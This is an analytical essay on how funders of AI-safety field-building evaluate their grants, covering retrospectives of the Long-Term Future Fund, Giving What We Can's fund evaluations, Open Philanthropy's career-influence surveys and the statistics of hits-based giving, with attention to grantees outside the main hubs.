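The smallest renewal that justifies a formal review depends heavily on how well the funder knows the grantee. If the funder thinks there is a 5% chance that the project is worthless, the benefit of catching bad projects barely exceeds the harm of rejecting good ones, so the renewal must be at least $1.6 million. If the chance is 40%, the threshold falls to about $11,000. A Berkeley funder is likely to be more uncertain about a group in Warsaw than about one nearby, so reviews should be most useful for the grantees that take the most work to assess.

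Funders could make small reviews quicker. A grantee might spend an hour preparing five numbers and a paragraph about what went wrong, and the funder might spend 15 minutes reviewing them. The funder could then investigate a random tenth of these reports properly, which would discourage exaggeration and show how reliable the rest were. Since the reports would contain mostly facts about activities, publishing them would be less awkward than publishing a manager's private opinion.

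The example also assumes that reviews are meant to stop bad grants. EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little, with a few great successes making up for them. For a funder like that, ending one weak $25,000 project saves little. Noticing that another project has done far better than expected could be worth much more, because the funder can expand it quickly or recommend it to a larger donor.

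That recommendation may matter more than the renewal. EA Funds describes small initial grants as a first step towards larger grants from institutions that rarely have time to evaluate small projects. The Transformative AI Fund expects to make few grants above $300,000, so a successful group outside the hubs will eventually need a funder that has never worked with it. A short written assessment from the first funder would be useful then, even if it had seemed like too much work for a decision about another $25,000.

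## What the retrospectives measured and concluded

Even if a funder doesn't review each grant before renewing it, the funder or an outsider can still look back at many grants together. In 2021, Sempere tried to find out what the LTFF's grants of November 2018 and April 2019 had achieved. Giving What We Can later examined how two funds chose their grants. Open Philanthropy asked people already in the field what had led them to join it.

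### What Sempere found online

Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April round, suggested the study. Sempere left out five grants worth $195,000, about a fifth of the money, because he saw a conflict of interest. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each of the other 23, hoping to get 80% of the value of a full evaluation in 20% of the time. He told a reader that he judged each grant on its own terms, by asking whether the grantee had achieved the purpose given in the fund's explanation or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

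| Outcome | Grants | Money | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), representing just over 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40% but didn't show how he calculated it. Excluding the six grants with very little information and counting only the six that beat expectations as successes gives 35%, but grants that did exactly what the fund expected would then not count as successes.

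The six grants with very little information could change the result a lot, because they account for 36% of the money. Leaving them out raises the success rate to 65% by number of grants and 63% by money. If all six succeeded, the figures would be 74% and 76%. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants, because a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

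Brief searches are especially likely to miss work outside the hubs. Most posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum are in English, so a course taught in Russian or an article in Japanese may never come up there. Workshops leave few traces in any language. If the Zürich workshop persuaded two people to apply for jobs in AI governance, they had no particular reason to write about it online.

The rating of a single grant can change the success rate by several percentage points. Kocherga's website was in Russian, and Sempere rated its grant with the help of answers from its organiser. If he had instead put it among the grants with very little information, the success rate would have fallen from 48% to 43% by number of grants and from about 41% to 34% by amount granted.

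A high rating didn't necessarily mean that a grant had reduced any risk. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his nine videos since the grant averaged 107,000 views, up from about 20,000 before. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but acknowledged that its value depended on whether the videos produced researchers or donors, or changed society more broadly, which was still uncertain.

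Grantees with experience in the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the rest. Sempere also reported that grants for conferences and workshops had generally been successful. That is encouraging for groups outside the hubs, many of which seek funding for events, although holding an event is easier than changing what its participants do afterwards.

He kept his notes on individual grants private, apart from those on Miles and Kocherga, because a bad review could distress a grantee and a mistaken one could unfairly harm them. Outsiders therefore can't see how he rated the Zürich workshop or AI Safety Camp's event near Madrid, or compare grantees in Europe with those in Berkeley. Separate totals for each region would have helped with that comparison, but the two rounds included so few European projects that readers might have guessed how he rated each one.

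Some of the LTFF's managers saw the private version and found it at least somewhat useful, but the fund didn't publicly link any later decision to it. Sempere thought that future evaluations could draw on the reviews that grantees sent to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which the managers' explanations rarely mention. The 23 grants he evaluated are less than 3% of the more than 820 that the fund eventually made.

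### How Giving What We Can judged two funds

Giving What We Can mostly asked whether donors should trust the people choosing the grants. Its researchers estimated in *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* that they had spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence.

Townsend saw at least some private information about every grant from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and nearly the full internal case for several. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six grants or investigations from Longview's wider work. For one of the fund's grants, Longview had consulted two well-qualified advisers and the previous funder, and had made part of the funding conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend found the reasoning logical, but he lacked the technical knowledge to check most of its premises.

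He could check the results of an older grant, because Longview had made forecasts for it and he knew the grantee. Public information showed that the grantee had met or beaten those forecasts. Longview had not tested them comprehensively in its own follow-up, and it told him that it now checks forecasts only when it renews a grant. This probably makes its forecasts look better than they are, since projects that go badly are less likely to be renewed.

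Townsend saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly and then declined to fund, so he could say little about whether Longview turned away good projects. Longview built its initial lists partly from recommendations by its network, whose size impressed him. A think tank in Warsaw, for example, might not have appeared in any of the documents he read if nobody in the network knew of it.

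Giving What We Can also had a conflict of interest. It started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants and wrote the public reports. Townsend admitted that those reports left out doubts that Longview had recorded internally. Giving What We Can handed over the fund's communications partway through the evaluation.

Its findings on the LTFF were more mixed. It concluded that the fund had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that the managers needed to reply faster and record more and better reasoning. Its summary gave no count of the LTFF grants it had examined. The criticism of the fund's records suggests that the private files behind some of its one-line database entries also lacked detail.

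Giving What We Can recommended both funds and decided to split its new Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them because it found no justifiable reason to prefer either. This retrospective clearly led to money going to funds, rather than to particular grantees. It did not compare grantees by region.

Giving What We Can's *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators* stated the aim of re-evaluating funds the organization already relied on. Two years later, Giving What We Can was still referring to the 2023 evaluation of the LTFF, and both funds were closing. It approached eight possible replacements in 2026, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. Giving What We Can expects results on that fund by December and plans more evaluations in early 2027.

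Donations that reached the Risks and Resilience Fund before October 2026 will still go to the two closing funds. Giving What We Can will probably hold at least part of what arrives later until it finishes the 2027 evaluations. On its page about EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, it explained that its conclusion about the LTFF doesn't apply to this successor, which has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. It considered it a good sign that the LTFF's managers gave the new fund money they could have used for the LTFF's own grants.

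### Asking people what brought them into the field

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who seemed likely to do valuable work and were working on, or interested in, AI risk, biosecurity and related causes. It asked what had influenced them. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 (about 90%) replied. Each received $200, or a donation of that size, for roughly three hours of answering questions.

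Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers chose whom to invite to the survey from people they already knew, looking for those with especially promising careers. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work because its advisers didn't know them.

Respondents listed the most important influences on their path and rated 34 organisations, writers and other possible influences. Staff turned the answers into "impact points". They also made a second version that weighted each person's answers by a private estimate of how much good that person's career would do. These estimates tended to be higher for people who had worked in the field longer.

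The closest thing to a regional result comes from *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), whose respondents mentioned 66 local effective altruism groups. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44% of all the groups' impact points, or 53% in the weighted version. The rest went to other groups, including those in London, at other American universities, and any in Prague or Singapore. Rose withheld some groups' names to protect respondents' anonymity, and warned that the four universities' groups were older than many others.

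The way staff chose respondents could exaggerate such a gap. Suppose groups in Oxford and Warsaw each bring ten people into AI safety, but the advisers know eight of the Oxford recruits and two of the Warsaw recruits. If the advisers invite the recruits they know and all of them reply, Oxford's group will seem four times as effective, although both groups brought in the same number of people.

Rose reported the respondents' fields and universities but not the countries where they lived. He found that 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. This partly reflects whom the advisers knew, so it isn't good evidence that talented people are rare elsewhere.

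The survey also reached few people who had tried to enter the field and left. Rose described the data as mainly about success stories. For example, a Polish student who attended a course, found no job in Warsaw and became a banker would probably not have received an invitation to take it. Her experience could show that the course had failed, or that it needed to help people find work abroad.

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team has reported some results from a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) reports that, in answer to an open-ended question, 60% named a project that the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours at 20% and effective altruism conferences at 12%.

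Bergal gave several reasons for caution. The team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity building themselves. Because the funder was running the survey, respondents may also have been more likely to think of projects it supported. Most of the effects dated from 2020 to 2022.

The 60% figure also doesn't show how many people would have entered the field without the funder's support. If one funder pays for most of the ways into a field, most people in it will have used something it paid for, whether or not they would have found another way in. Arb Research's study of AI Safety Camp has the same gap.

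The published results list influences by name but not by country. AI Safety Camp is not on the list, where the smallest entries had five mentions each. The camp did better in Arb's survey, but Arb contacted the camp's own participants, whereas Bergal's team looked for people in the wider field.

The figure has since been repeated without all of these cautions. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites it as "over 60%" in arguing that the field would have grown much less without such projects. 80,000 Hours was among the projects that respondents named most often, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

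### How the answers changed Open Philanthropy's work

The closest thing to a public review of the capacity-building grants is an update Claire Zabel, who led the team, wrote for Open Philanthropy in early 2022. The team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021. Zabel wrote that the survey and some unpublished analysis suggested the team's grantees were mostly recruiting promising people at reasonable rates.

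She concluded that evaluating similar grants more thoroughly would seldom change the decision to fund them. The team therefore began spending less time on evaluation and more on creating programmes that people could apply to. This change was one way the 2020 survey affected later decisions.

Zabel argued that a funder learns much less from the fifth evaluation of a grantee than from the first. This is a good reason to spend less time on an organisation that staff know well, but it applies much less to a new group in Budapest, whose first evaluation may be the only one.

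She also estimated that the best tenth of the team's grants did at least ten times as much good per dollar as the worst tenth, even among those good enough to fund. If that is right, evaluation can be valuable even if no project is rejected, because it can show which ones to expand. Money seemed plentiful when she wrote. After FTX collapsed that November, funders had more reason to compare projects that all seemed worth supporting.

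Zabel didn't compare results by country, but she hoped to fund more translation and university groups outside the English-speaking West. She expected extra recruiting to achieve less where there was already a lot of it. Four English-speaking universities dominated the survey's results for groups, but the survey measured what groups had achieved so far, while Zabel was considering where additional money would help most.

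She gave no cost per person recruited. For another of the funder's programmes, Basnak (2025) did publish a comparable figure in *Reflecting on Our Recent Effective Giving RFP*, reporting $1,565,333 in grants to 11 organisations that raise money for charities and estimating that each dollar would bring in about $4.30. That was a forecast, and donations are much easier to count than changes of career. Still, a rough estimate, with its assumptions stated, would let readers see what the capacity-building team believes it is getting for its money.

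### Hits have to be found

Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might mean that the LTFF was taking the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, in which a few large successes have to make up for many failures. One reader of the results wondered whether the fund had taken too little risk.

The success rate can't settle the matter. In a hypothetical example, three funds each make 23 grants, and an ordinary success is worth 1.

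| Fund | Ordinary successes | Hits | Success rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 18 | None | 78% | 18 |
| Bold, with a hit | 2 | One, worth 50 | 13% | 52 |
| Bold, without a hit | 3 | None | 13% | 3 |

The two bold funds have the same success rate, but one has achieved about 17 times as much as the other. A donor can tell them apart only by identifying the exceptionally successful grant. Sempere's categories couldn't identify it, because a grant that slightly exceeded expectations would get the same rating as one that transformed the field.

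The lack of a hit is also weak evidence against a fund that has made few grants or made them recently. If one grant in 100 becomes a hit, a set of 23 grants has a 79% chance of containing none. A set of 820 should contain about eight, and the chance of none is less than 1 in 3,000. A fund as large as the LTFF should eventually be able to name some hits.

By the same calculation, a fund that had made 30 grants to non-hub grantees would have a 74% chance of seeing no hits even if those grantees were as promising as everyone else, so it would be too early to judge them on that result.

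One possible success is the LTFF's support for Marius Hobbhahn, who used a grant in 2022 to do AI safety research alongside his doctorate and later founded Apollo Research. He told Bergal that personal grants had been very important to him, but he also credited MATS, his mentor there, people he talked to in the Bay Area and Apollo's initial funders. If each of them claimed full credit for Apollo, donors would count the same achievement several times.

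Bergal chose Hobbhahn partly because his work was already visibly successful. Starting from successful people is a good way to find successful grants, but it leaves out the grants that led nowhere. Sempere avoided that problem by starting from the grants, but two years may have been too soon for the largest successes to appear. Using both methods on the same set of grants would give a much better idea of whether the successes justified the failures.

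Townsend wanted a later evaluation to study the Emerging Challenges Fund's past hits, but Giving What We Can did not include one in its 2026 plans. Funders could make such a study easier by writing down, when they make a grant, what a hit would look like and when it might appear. For a training programme in Manila, a hit might be a graduate leading a research team five years later. An evaluator could then look for such graduates in Manila, including any who were unknown in Berkeley.
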